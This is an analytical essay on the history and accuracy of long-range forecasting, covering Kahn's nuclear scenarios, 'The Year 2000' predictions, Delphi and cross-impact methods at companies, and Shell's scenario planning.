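Many critics thought Kahn should not have written about nuclear war in such detail. Kahn (1962) answered them at length in *In Defense of Thinking*, taken from the opening of *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. Some called him callous, and he replied that nobody wants a surgeon to keep dwelling on the patient's family during an operation. Others said that rational analysis was useless when leaders might be irrational, which Kahn compared to saying that an engineer could not design a safety system for an asylum. A third group wanted the work kept secret, and he objected that voters in a democracy have to settle the matter when experts disagree.

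The director Stanley Kubrick read *On Thermonuclear War* and made *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a satire about a machine that automatically destroys the world if anyone attacks its owner. The idea for this Doomsday Machine came from Kahn. Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022) points out that he had considered it as a deterrent and rejected it. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable, and no one could control a machine built to ignore human decisions. He used the machine as an extreme example to show what was wrong with an idea, but many people thought he was recommending it.

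A reviewer in The New York Review of Books raised a subtler objection. Kahn, the reviewer argued, made nuclear war ordinary by dividing it into small, familiar steps, when for most people the only guarantee against it was that it was unthinkable. Kahn seemed to share some of this worry. He sympathised with people who feared that believing in nuclear bargaining made both sides more likely to try it. But he expected governments to escalate anyway, and thought it better that they do so with some knowledge of the risks. The reviewer called this "not such a bad" answer.

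Kahn compared silence about nuclear war with silence about forced prostitution in Victorian England, where the trade lasted longer because people could not decently discuss it. The comparison is fair for the public, who cannot demand safer arrangements if they do not know the danger. It is less convincing for political leaders and their advisers, because a president who reads about limited nuclear war may find an option that had not occurred to him, whereas the Victorian traffickers did not need a public debate to learn their trade. Governments have not used nuclear weapons in war since Kahn wrote, but that record can't settle the argument, because both his warnings and the horror he wanted people to set aside would have encouraged restraint.

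### What can be tested

Kahn insisted that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and according to Millett he saw no use for probabilities in his scenarios. He accepted that no one could test a scenario objectively until its date was close, and sometimes not even then. The escalation ladder has no date, and Kahn's claim that no path is inevitable would fit a crisis that stopped at rung 12 as well as one that went all the way to rung 44.

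Readers can still immediately check a scenario's physical claims, such as the range of a missile or the damage from a bomb, against measurements. They can also look for contradictions and missing causes. Kahn thought most scenarios failed on consistency and even more on completeness. In a typical story, a crisis on the roads to Berlin grows into a major war. The author describes Soviet missiles in detail but says little about Soviet farming or relations with Romania, so readers can't tell whether these factors would have mattered.

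Kahn's remedy was to have a group construct a range of "alternative world futures" before anyone wrote a story. The group rated each world on the same list of variables, such as the unity of each bloc and the success of arms control, on a scale from three minuses to three pluses. Using the same list for every world makes omissions easier to notice. The ratings are still the group's opinions, though, and Kahn expected many of the worlds to look silly in hindsight.

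He also argued that mistakes about particulars might not matter. By 1975 France might be weak, but Italy or Japan could pose the problems that planners had imagined coming from France. That is often good enough for designing forces to deal with a new nuclear power, but it also makes the scenario harder to refute, because almost any assertive country could count as confirming it.

The figures that Hudson's researchers supplied as background are easier to judge. Using growth rates that the 1963 report itself called naive, they projected a world population of 6.6 billion in 2003, close to the actual figure of about 6.4 billion. The same table gave the Soviet Union 442 million people in 2003, twelve years after the country had broken up. Extrapolating growth rates could not show planners that one of the two main powers in nearly all their scenarios would disappear.

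Kahn's books also contain ordinary predictions, some worded so that they could not be proved wrong. In *On Escalation* he wrote that fifty or sixty countries "might" suddenly acquire nuclear weapons in the 1980s or 1990s. This did not happen, but he had said only that it was possible. He also called cheap, small fusion weapons "very likely attainable within a decade or two", and that forecast failed. Two years later, in *The Year 2000*, he and Anthony Wiener made many more forecasts that could be proved wrong.

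## The Year 2000: Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and their accuracy

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn and his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener, grew out of work for the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up in 1965 under the sociologist Daniel Bell. The Commission's thirty or so members wanted a common starting point for discussing policy, so they asked Kahn, a fellow member, to compile likely and possible developments. He and Wiener published a shorter version of the book in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus* about the Commission's work.

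In a lecture at Tufts University that shared the book's title, *The Year 2000*, Kahn said that 33 years was about the right span for studying problems such as cities, race relations and the development of poor countries, because governments can change little about them in ten years. He admitted that his institute did not yet do such studies well enough to trust their guidance.

### From old trends to a "surprise-free" future

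Kahn and Wiener started with 13 connected trends that they thought had run through Western history for centuries. They included a more secular and worldly culture, the growth of science, industrialisation, urbanisation, rising population, wider education and a growing capacity for mass destruction. Kahn and Wiener expected all 13 to continue until 2000.

Kahn and Wiener then divided the century into thirds and asked what a sensible observer would have expected at the start of each. An observer in 1900 would have expected more progress under Western leadership. By 1933 the First World War had devastated Europe, five dynasties had fallen, Communists ruled Russia and the world was in a depression. The next third brought another world war, mass murder, nuclear weapons and the end of most colonial empires. Kahn and Wiener thought probably no one in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of this.

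Finally, Kahn and Wiener extended the trends, with statistics where they had them, into a "surprise-free" projection, which they defined as the future that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. The projection also included whatever theories they already accepted. For example, continuing the growth of world population gave 7.2 billion people in 2000, but they expected growth to slow and projected 6.4 billion. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so their adjustment removed most of the error. Gordon and Helmer's panel had also expected a slowdown, but overestimated it and forecast a billion too few people.

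Kahn and Wiener explained that a "surprise-free" projection could be more probable than any other single future and still have much less than a one in a hundred chance of coming true. If each of the 13 trends had an independent 90 percent chance of continuing, all of them would continue only about a quarter of the time. The trends support one another, so the real chance might have been higher, but the projection also left out wars, revolutions, depressions and new mass movements. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a third of a century without many surprises would be very surprising. They were still willing to bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third of the century would bring fewer big surprises than either of the first two. They would probably have won, since that period brought no world war and no slump as deep as that of the 1930s.

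Kahn and Wiener called the surprise-free future the Standard World and added eight "canonical variations". In two of them nations cooperated more closely, in three they turned inward, and in three there was more disorder. None contained a large war between the main powers. The variations also shared one set of projections for the ten biggest economies, so a peaceful, cooperative world grew about as fast as a troubled and violent one. Kahn and Wiener recognised that growth might well differ between the variations, but said that it need not. Using the same projections made the variations much less useful for studying how political trouble could affect prosperity.

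### An example: the American economy

The projections for national economies rest on compound growth. For gross national product (GNP), the value of what a country's residents produce in a year, the calculation is:

GNP in 2000 = GNP in 1965 × (1 + yearly growth rate)³⁵

In their Daedalus article, Kahn and Wiener forecast that American GNP in 2000 would be somewhere from less than $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, with their best estimate close to the top. GNP was $692 billion in 1965, so the range implied annual growth of roughly 2.2 to 5 percent, measured in 1965 prices.

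The economy actually grew by about 3.4 percent a year, which takes it to roughly $2,200 billion. That is inside the forecast range but more than 40 percent below its top. The range was so wide that only an exceptional boom or a very long stagnation would have put the result outside it.

An extrapolation depends a lot on which past years the forecaster extends. A Hudson Institute text on extrapolation gives the example of a country whose economy has long grown by 2 percent a year but by 6 percent in the past decade. Over 35 years, the economy would double at the first rate and grow almost eightfold at the second. Kahn and Wiener wrote towards the end of an unusually long boom, and they believed governments had learned to keep their economies growing steadily. At one of the Commission's meetings, the oceanographer Roger Revelle described the opposite mistake. Federal planners in 1935 had forecast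 165 million Americans by 1990, but there were already 190 million in 1965. The planners had said their figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the Depression continued, but everyone ignored that condition.

Economic growth in the rich countries slowed sharply after 1973. Kahn and Martel (1974), in *Hudson Standard World #1*, still thought world output growth might rise from its postwar average of 5 percent a year to perhaps 6 percent over the next decade, barring a depression or a long recession, and would decline only after 1985. Growth over that decade was nearer 3 percent. They also expected the world population growth rate to peak between 1975 and 1985, but it had already peaked in the 1960s. They were right that both rates would eventually fall, but both declines had already begun when they wrote.

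### One hundred innovations

The best-known part of the book is a list of 100 technical innovations. In the Daedalus version, Kahn and Wiener wrote that these would "almost certainly" occur by 2000 and that each was important enough to make a significant difference. They expected most people to see the first 25 as clear progress, and they called the next 25 controversial. They included the other 50 because they were interesting and to show that a list of 100 was fairly easy to produce.

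Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to grade the list. Each worked independently and gave every item a score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 simply wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports that an item counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45 percent of the items passed. These were the four best and the four worst:

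| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

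The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They tended to agree about clearly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts, and disagree about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

An item could fail even if seven of the eight judges thought it had happened. If those seven gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125, which was too high to pass. It would have passed if one of the seven had also found the prediction remarkable. Muehlhauser doubted that averaging such scores affected the overall picture much, but counting every item that most judges thought had happened could have given a total noticeably higher than 45.

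Accuracy also varied a lot by subject. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50 percent at most in any other field. If computing and communication made up a fifth of the list, the success rate for everything else would be about 36 percent.

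### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright's explanation is that computing and communications technology had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and that anyone could see this in 1967. Lower costs let more people use the technology and find new applications for it, which kept the trend going. Albright advised forecasters to look for similar trends today.

Some evidence supports this advice. Mullins analysed 423 long-term forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report* and found that those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. But forecasts about the economy were the least accurate, even though economists have long series of figures to extend. A forecaster needs a trend that will last, and it is hard to know in advance which trends will. By 1967, aircraft had been getting faster for sixty years, and Kahn and Wiener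 put giant supersonic jets on their list. Airlines flew only a handful of Concordes and retired the last in 2003.

The economist John Kay read the Hudson list differently, suggesting that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened. Only in electronics would they have underestimated the pace. On this account, Kahn and Wiener were optimistic about nearly everything, and were right in the one large field that advanced fast enough to justify their optimism. If they had recognised that computing was an exception, they should have been more confident about business computers than about human hibernation, but they called both almost certain. Albright's trend may well explain why the computing forecasts came true, but the list gives little reason to think that Kahn and Wiener knew which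 of their forecasts to trust.

### What a score of 45 percent means

The score an old forecast gets depends partly on its wording. One item on the list was "permanent manned satellite and lunar installations" together with interplanetary travel. The first crew moved into the International Space Station in November 2000, but no one has lived on the Moon or visited another planet, so a judge could call the item partly right or mostly wrong. Another item was the commercial extraction of oil from shale. In the 1960s that usually meant heating a kind of rock until it gave off oil, which never became a large industry. American companies have since produced enormous amounts of oil by fracturing shale underground, so a judge today might well count the forecast as correct.

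Since 2000, rocket companies have learned to reuse boosters, and effective drugs for controlling appetite and weight have come into wide use. Both were on the list but missed the deadline, which is a more serious failure for someone who had to plan for 2000 than for someone who only wanted to know what was possible.

The list also mixed easy forecasts with hard ones. Engineers were already using lasers for several purposes in 1967, and almost any increase in organ transplantation would make it "more extensive." Human hibernation would have needed a major discovery. Kahn and Wiener could have raised their score by adding easy items, without knowing any more about the future. Fred Iklé pointed out in the same issue of Daedalus that people can make many trivial or useless predictions that turn out to be true.

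A score also doesn't reflect what the forecasters left out. Kahn and Wiener's list omits satellite navigation and medical scanners such as CT and MRI, though both were in wide use by 2000.

The best way to judge difficulty would be to compare the list with forecasts that other informed people made in 1967 about the same hundred items, but no one collected any. The judges could not easily reconstruct such forecasts from memory, because people who know that home computers arrived may find the forecast obvious, or may read a vague phrase as a description of something they own. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists the lack of a baseline among the main reasons it is hard to learn from old forecasts, along with the fact that forecasters rarely stated their confidence in numbers.

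Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each of their hundred innovations. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser thought this could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen or that they agreed only that most had a good chance. He preferred the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent, so the first hundred should all have been above 83 percent.

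The words "almost certainly" in the Daedalus article, which Muehlhauser did not cite, also favour his reading. But Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading, even if a less strict pass mark would have given them ten or fifteen more successes. If they agreed with 92 of the estimates and took "very likely" to mean only 70 percent, they should still have expected at least 64 successes. Untrained people do better on general knowledge questions, where they are typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

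### The Standard World and the real one

The population projections were among the book's best. Kahn and Wiener expected 1.3 billion people in China and a billion in India, and both figures were within about 6 percent of the actual populations. Population changes slowly, and most of the adults of 2000 were already alive in 1967.

The baseline did much worse on politics. Kahn and Wiener assumed that border changes among established nations would be few and minor. They forecast a Soviet population of 350 million and listed East Germany and Pakistan among the coming intermediate powers. Pakistan lost more than half its population when Bangladesh became independent in 1971. East Germany joined West Germany in 1990, and by 1993 the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had all broken up. Kahn and Wiener came closest to this in two of their variations, which had a weakened Communist movement.

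Kahn and Wiener's failure on China is more interesting because they had considered what happened. They listed a dynamic China growing by 10 percent a year among the surprises they explicitly ruled out, and its official growth rate from 1978 to 2000 was close to that. They had also noticed that Chinese communities were prospering almost everywhere except in China, and that economies such as Taiwan's and Hong Kong's were growing by about 8 percent a year. They nevertheless thought China's return to its former standing was unlikely or at best an open question. Two of their variations explored a dynamic Europe or Japan, but none centred on a booming China. Leaving a boom out of the baseline was understandable in 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, but alternative futures exist to cover such cases, and they did not develop this one.

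Kahn and Wiener did expect Japan's rise, which continued for another two decades. In 1974 Kahn and Martel thought that Japan would probably pass the United States in GNP per person by 1985. It did so in 1987 at market exchange rates, after a sharp rise in the yen, but not in purchasing power. In his Tufts lecture, Kahn also called it feasible to triple income per person in Latin America and India by 2000. Income per person rather less than doubled in Latin America and somewhat more than doubled in India.

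Kahn and Wiener expected the rich countries to become "postindustrial" societies, a term they took from Bell. Most people would work in services, incomes would have a floor, and efficiency would matter less. They were right about services. They also expected business firms to stop being the main source of innovation, but by 2000 American companies were paying for about two thirds of the country's research and development, a much larger share than in the 1960s. Wilder predictions were common at the time. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* quoted an estimate that by 2000 even families without work would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. The typical American family's income in 2000 was worth about $10,000 in those dollars.

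Kahn and Wiener also predicted that nearly half of all Americans would live in three giant urban regions, which they named Boswash (Boston to Washington), Chipitts (Chicago to Pittsburgh) and Sansan (from Santa Barbara, or even San Francisco, to San Diego). They projected just under 80 million people for Boswash, but the corridor had only about 50 million in 2000, partly because many Americans had moved to Texas, Florida and other southern states. Their projection of 20 million for Southern California was about right.

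Some changes missing from the baseline were predictable. According to Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?*, Bell later conceded that the year-2000 forecasters had failed to mention the dramatic change in the role of women. The share of American women in the labour force rose from about 41 percent in 1967 to 60 percent in 2000, and it had already been rising for decades. A method built on long-term trends should have caught this change, but only if the forecasters included it in their list of trends.

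### Computers as collaborators

Kahn and Wiener expected people to have computers at home and to share larger ones for a metered fee, much as companies now rent computing power over the internet. They also foresaw pocket telephones. Bell, in his introduction to the Daedalus issue, imagined a national network that would provide library services and shopping through tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices. By 2000 several hundred million people were using the internet. Bell had the right idea but underestimated the network's size by a factor of thousands, which fits Kay's point about electronics.

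One of the hundred innovations was the widespread use of computers for professional help with translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design, and "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". In 2000, computers were common tools in most of these fields, but hardly anyone would have called one a collaborator. Current AI models translate, write programs, suggest diagnoses and work on research problems with mathematicians, so the phrase fits the computers of 2026 quite well.

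The book put "true" artificial intelligence among the 25 less likely possibilities, with odds between one to five and five to one. That was fairly restrained for its time. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* places the peak of AI excitement between 1956 and 1973, and RAND's automation panel had recently expected a machine with an IQ score above 150 by 1990. Few people would say that true artificial intelligence had arrived by 2000. The list did not define "true", so whether it has arrived since depends on the definition used.

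## Delphi and scenarios in companies: TRW, Bell Canada and Shell

The companies that took up Delphi and scenarios in the 1960s had to decide what to develop and build. So besides a list of likely inventions, they wanted to know which of their products were at risk, what customers would buy and, in Shell's case, whether oil would stay cheap.

### TRW and the electric car

In 1965 TRW, an American maker of car parts and electronics, began a study of future technology using a version of Delphi it named Probe. By June 1966 it had a fifty-page document containing 401 forecasts. Lawrence Day (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, a collection edited by Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff, calls this the best-known corporate use of the method.

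The first Probe gave planners little to work with. Harper North and Donald Pyke, who ran it, found some answers so loose that they rewrote them. Many of the forecast events were also far too big for TRW to bring about alone. Pyke therefore drew charts of the smaller developments that would have to come first, and looked for products that TRW could sell along the way. One chart started from a forecast that three-dimensional colour films would be made with lasers by about 1972. The possible by-products included better laser machining and denser information storage.

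The charts also showed threats to TRW's business. One forecast had battery-powered vehicles in common use by 1980, and TRW was the leading American producer of engine valves, which electric cars do not need. The threat was real, but the forecast was about forty years too early. A valve maker could have used the chart to decide what to watch for, but would have left a profitable market decades too soon if it had relied on the date.

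For the second Probe, TRW asked about 140 of its technical staff when each development would arrive, how much customers would want it and how hard it would be to produce. The last two questions were sensible additions for a company, but nearly everyone on the panel was a scientist or engineer, so the demand ratings came from people who might hope to build the products. TRW also started the second Probe before it had made much use of the first.

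### Bell Canada's two kinds of expert

Bell Canada, the telephone company for Ontario and Quebec, was similarly short of information in the late 1960s. Its planners expected computers and video to change what people sent over telephone lines, but they knew little about what Canadians would want. They ran six Delphi studies, covering education, medicine, business and the home. In several, they asked when a service would reach 20 percent and 55 percent of its market. These percentages are much clearer than "commonplace", the kind of wording Sackman criticised.

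For the study of home services, the planners could not agree on who counted as an expert, so they recruited two panels, one of housewives and one of people who researched or planned such services. Both panels answered the same questions and then saw each other's results and comments.

The panels agreed that people would order dry groceries and some perishable food electronically from home. The housewives trusted the shop more than the experts did, so they thought people would buy several other kinds of product this way too. But some also said shopping was a welcome break in the day, which the technical experts could easily have overlooked. One housewife expected clothes to be difficult because endless returns would defeat the purpose. Returns did become a large cost for online clothes shops, but people still bought clothes online sooner and more readily than groceries.

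A single panel would have produced one median and hidden the disagreement. The disagreement was probably more useful than the median to a company designing a service, because it showed which assumptions to test on customers.

Day reported that the six studies had given Bell Canada much more information for planning. The planners stored each forecast in a computerised database and combined it with market research and trend figures when they wrote proposals. Day thought Delphi results alone could rarely settle a business question. He also described colleagues who treated the panels' answers as company policy, despite explicit disclaimers in the reports, and readers who overestimated the precision of computer-printed statistics.

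Companies also had difficulty keeping the results secret. Outside experts usually took part in return for a copy of the results, which they passed on to colleagues. A company could keep the results private by using only its own staff, but it lost the views of outsiders. Day's account is useful on these practical matters, but he was describing his own company's work, and he named no investment that turned out better because of a Delphi study.

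### The Institute for the Future

Other companies paid someone else to run their panels. Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future in 1968, according to the Institute's *Our Future History*. Soon AT&T was paying it for a study of the telephone industry, the paper maker MacMillan Bloedel for one on newsprint, and the Swedish insurer Skandia for one on losses caused by computer systems. The Institute published its results, so the sponsors' competitors could read them too.

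One of these studies, on plastics, shows how few experts a forecast could rest on. Selwyn Enzer of the Institute gave a panel a list of 37 plastics and 16 competing materials and asked which would change enough by 1985 to affect their use. The members were so specialised that Enzer stopped after two rounds instead of the planned three. He warned that some estimates for newly suggested materials came from only two or three people who knew the material.

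The panel expected the price of ABS, a tough plastic used in telephones and car parts, to fall by about 30 percent by 1985. Manufacturers make ABS from oil and gas, and within a few years the price of oil had quadrupled. The specialists knew a lot about plastics, but the price also depended on events in the Middle East. Forecasters needed a way to link events in one field to events in another.

### How one event changes the odds of another

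An ordinary Delphi study asks about each event separately. Readers who want to know the chance that two events will both happen may multiply their probabilities, which is correct only if neither event affects the other. Gordon and Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to account for such effects.

They first used it in a game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away for publicity. According to *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994), each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the chances of others. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely. Sometimes the best investment was a minor event that helped bring about the one they wanted.

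Suppose a panel gives a 60 percent chance that most homes will have a computer terminal and a 50 percent chance that shopping from home will become common. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. But the panel thinks terminals would raise the chance of home shopping to 75 percent. The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent.

The same figures also determine the chance of home shopping without terminals, *x*:

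0.50 = 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × *x*

This gives *x* = 0.125, or 12.5 percent. A telephone company can use this result to test a policy. If subsidies raised the chance of widespread terminals from 60 to 80 percent, the chance of home shopping would rise to 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125).

The calculation can also expose contradictions in an expert's estimates. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, with terminals in 60 of them and home shopping in 50. At least 10 futures must contain both, and at most 50 can. The chance of home shopping given terminals must therefore be between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17 and 83 percent. An expert who says 90 percent has to change that estimate or at least one of the other two. Gordon thought that learning from such corrections was one of the method's main benefits.

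When there are many events, a computer picks one at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the chances of the others before picking the next. It adjusts each chance by multiplying the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the example, terminals triple the odds of home shopping from 1 to 3. If an earlier event had cut the chance of home shopping to 25 percent, or odds of one third, terminals would triple the odds to 1, or a 50 percent chance. The computer repeats the process many times and counts how often each event happens.

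Cross-impact analysis requires experts to estimate how each event would affect every other, which takes 90 estimates for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon joked that people were likely to fall asleep before they finished. He also admitted that nobody had shown estimates of this kind to be more accurate than ordinary ones. Because the method compares events in pairs, it misses combined effects, such as a service that succeeds only if terminals are cheap and regulators allow it.

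Gordon's own illustration, about the chemical industry, has a further problem. In its figures, the chance of declining returns on conventional research is 20 percent, or 5 percent if computers take over much of the work. When he made the computer event certain and ran the program, the chance fell only to 13 percent, about half the expected drop. The likely cause is that the program processes events in random order. In about half the runs, it determines the research outcome before the computer event, which then can't affect that outcome. The other changes in his tests are also roughly half as large as the experts' figures imply.

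In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out requirements for a consistent set of probabilities and expressed misgivings about practice at the time. Helmer was too generous when he called the completed table of impacts the next best thing to a theory, because its entries are guesses. But the table does let other people see and challenge those guesses, which they cannot do when a planner simply assumes that events are independent.

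Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI, dealt with connections by looking for conditions that fitted together. They divided society into about six areas, such as the economy and foreign relations, and listed five or six possible conditions for each. Six areas with five conditions each give 15,625 combinations. According to Fosbrook, the researchers discarded the inconsistent ones and eventually wrote up five main futures. Their sponsor, the US government, found the work unusable and ended the funding in 1972. Companies were more receptive, and SRI's *Scenario planning* names Shell, ARCO and DuPont among the users of its approach.

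### From Kahn to Shell

Shell was a group of more than 300 companies in over 100 countries. In 1965 it introduced a computerised system, Unified Planning Machinery, to forecast its activities from the oil well to the petrol pump. The system assumed that the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s would continue. Shell's planners soon doubted this, and some turned to Kahn.

In 1966 Shell's exploration division began to try the Hudson Institute's scenarios as a way to judge political risks. Shell's directors had heard that their rival Exxon was using the institute's work on the year 2000, and they asked the economist Ted Newland to think about the distant future. Newland and Pierre Wack, the chief economist of Shell's French company, attended Kahn's seminars. Shell later paid to take part in Hudson's study of the business environment.

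Wack joined the planning group in London in 1971 and led its scenario team with Newland. Shell had already shown scenarios to senior managers, who had not found them useful enough to adopt across the company. Wack's main change was to separate what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain. He compared this to the Ganges, where people downstream can be sure of floods within days of heavy monsoon rain on the upper basin but cannot know how everyone will react.

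Kahn had also worked out the consequences of existing trends, but he often wanted planners to consider a wider range of wars and futures, while Wack wanted to change what particular managers believed about their own business. His team interviewed the managers to find out what they took for granted, sometimes by asking what they would want to know if the interviewer were a wizard who could see the future. The scenarios were supposed to address those assumptions. This made them more relevant to decisions than a general set of possible worlds, but it also made their success depend on persuasion. Newland thought the presentation was at least as important as the scenarios.

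### Why oil producers might sell less

In two articles for *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack explained that his team had asked what each oil-producing country would want to do. Most forecasts in the oil industry started from demand and assumed that the Middle East would supply as much oil as consumers wanted.

Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend much more money. Iran could spend more, but its reserves were smaller, so it had good reason to seek a higher price for each barrel. No major exporter had both the oil to keep expanding production and a pressing need for more income. Wack's team concluded that the producers would eventually limit supply or raise prices.

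A higher price normally increases supply, but it could reduce the supply of oil. Suppose an oil-exporting government needs $6 billion a year. It has to sell 3 billion barrels at $2 each, but only 1 billion at $6, and it can leave the rest in the ground for later. André Bénard, a Shell managing director, made the same argument about OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, in a 1980 article that Fosbrook discusses.

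The reasoning worked well for the 1970s but less well for the 1980s. The scenarios had explained why OPEC's members might hold back supply, but OPEC could not control production elsewhere. High prices encouraged people to use less oil and companies to produce it in places such as the North Sea and Alaska. In 1986 the price roughly halved.

### What managers heard before October 1973

Fosbrook quotes an internal Shell study from December 1967, in which planners wrote that growth in the oil business might turn down "at or soon after the end of the century". They were already questioning endless growth, but they placed the change about a generation away.

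By 1973 the team was telling Shell's managing directors that the industry was about to enter "the rapids". Fosbrook describes three possible courses for the oil price, which could rise slowly, collapse, or rise quickly and stay high. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East and Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the price had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. One of the three courses matched what happened, but together they covered almost every possible outcome.

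Wack's 1985 account makes a stronger claim, that managers also saw a scenario in which the old growth continued, along with what it would require: very lucky exploration, producers content to use up their oil as fast as consumers wanted it, and no serious interruption of supply. The team called these "miracles". If managers heard this before October 1973, they had a real warning that the future they were investing for was very unlikely. The planners expected the break around the end of 1975, when a price agreement signed in Tehran would run out, and did not predict the war or the embargo.

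Wack wrote this account twelve years later, when everyone knew what had happened. Even the diagram of the rapids in Fosbrook's dissertation comes from Wack's article. Shell's insiders also organised the only public collection of its scenario records, so outsiders have little to check the account against. This does not prove that Wack invented anything, but it is a reason to be less confident in the details.

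### What Shell did, and how the legend grew

The usual story is that Shell reacted faster than its rivals once oil prices rose. It slowed investment in new refineries and tankers while others kept expanding, and it adapted refineries to make more of the lighter fuels, for which demand held up. *The Art of the Long View* (1991), by Peter Schwartz, who later led the scenario team, adds that Shell rose from one of the weaker large oil companies to one of the two biggest.

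Shell also made expensive mistakes in the same period. Around the end of 1973 it bought half of General Atomic, an American builder of nuclear reactors, and lost heavily when electricity companies cancelled their orders. Nuclear power was a reasonable investment for anyone who expected oil to stay expensive, but being right about the oil price did not guarantee that reactors would sell.

Accounts from the 1970s were much less dramatic than the later story. In an article written in October 1978, Hans DuMoulin and John Eyre of Shell presented scenarios as a way to cope with uncertain oil supplies and slower growth. Their three scenarios were called "mirage", "mini-crises" and "abrupt fall of supply". The Iranian revolution soon cut Iran's oil exports, and prices more than doubled. One of Shell's scenarios fitted, as in 1973, but the names suggest that they ranged from a false alarm to a sudden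 shortage. According to Fosbrook, neither this article nor Bénard's mentioned Wack.

Fosbrook traces the legend of Wack as a mystic who could see the future to the business journalist Art Kleiner, who wrote about him in 1989. Kleiner then ghostwrote Schwartz's book and another by the former Shell planner Arie de Geus. Readers who found the same story in all three might have thought they were independent accounts, but Kleiner had worked on each. Wack denied some of the mysticism, saying that the "remarkable people" he looked for were simply unconventional and very observant.

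Fosbrook reports that Michael Jefferson, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who had all worked at Shell, also regard it as an urban myth that scenarios enabled the company to anticipate the crises of 1973 and 1979. Fosbrook doubts that there was any direct link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success. This evidence explains how the story spread better than it shows what happened in Shell's investment meetings, so it does not rule out a modest effect. Wack himself was fairly modest about how often scenarios succeed. He wrote that they have to give managers a new way of seeing their business, and that "more often than not it does not happen".

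### Does scenario planning improve company performance?

We cannot answer this question from Shell's success, because nobody knows how Shell would have done without scenarios. Other companies' experience varied. General Electric was using scenarios by 1967, before Shell's became famous, and Fosbrook notes that it still lost a lot of market share in the 1980s.

Researchers have tried to compare larger numbers of firms. In *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (2001), Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis reported on British water companies and information technology consultancies. In studies they called exploratory, they found only mixed evidence that scenario planning was associated with better results. Companies that use scenarios may also differ from others in size, wealth or management, so even a clear difference in profits would not show that the scenarios had caused it.

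Rohrbeck and Kum used a better design in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018). They assessed in 2008 how well firms' methods for studying the future matched their needs, then examined the firms' performance in 2015. The well-prepared firms were more profitable and more likely to lead their industries. Because the assessment came first, later success could not have influenced it. But good managers might study the future carefully and also run profitable companies for other reasons. The researchers also measured foresight in general, of which scenarios are only one part, so their result is weak evidence about scenarios.

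Laboratory experiments can show whether a scenario changes people's judgments, but not whether it raises a company's profits. A firm with hundreds of subsidiaries could test the effect on profits by choosing half of them at random to work through scenarios before their next investment plan, giving the others the same time with ordinary forecasts, and comparing the results several years later. The outcome would still depend partly on luck, since a few large projects can dominate a subsidiary's profits, and on whether the period included a shock like the 1973 oil crisis.

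## How detailed stories change judgments of probability

Scenario writers from Kahn to Wack hoped to change how people thought about the future. In July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested how a scenario affects people's judgment of an event's probability. They reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that adding a single clause led professional forecasters to give an event a higher probability when it should have led them to give a lower one.

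### The test in Istanbul

Most of the 115 participants worked as analysts for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the United States and the Soviet Union at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both "a Russian invasion of Poland" and the same suspension. An invasion was a current fear because the Polish government had imposed martial law the previous December.

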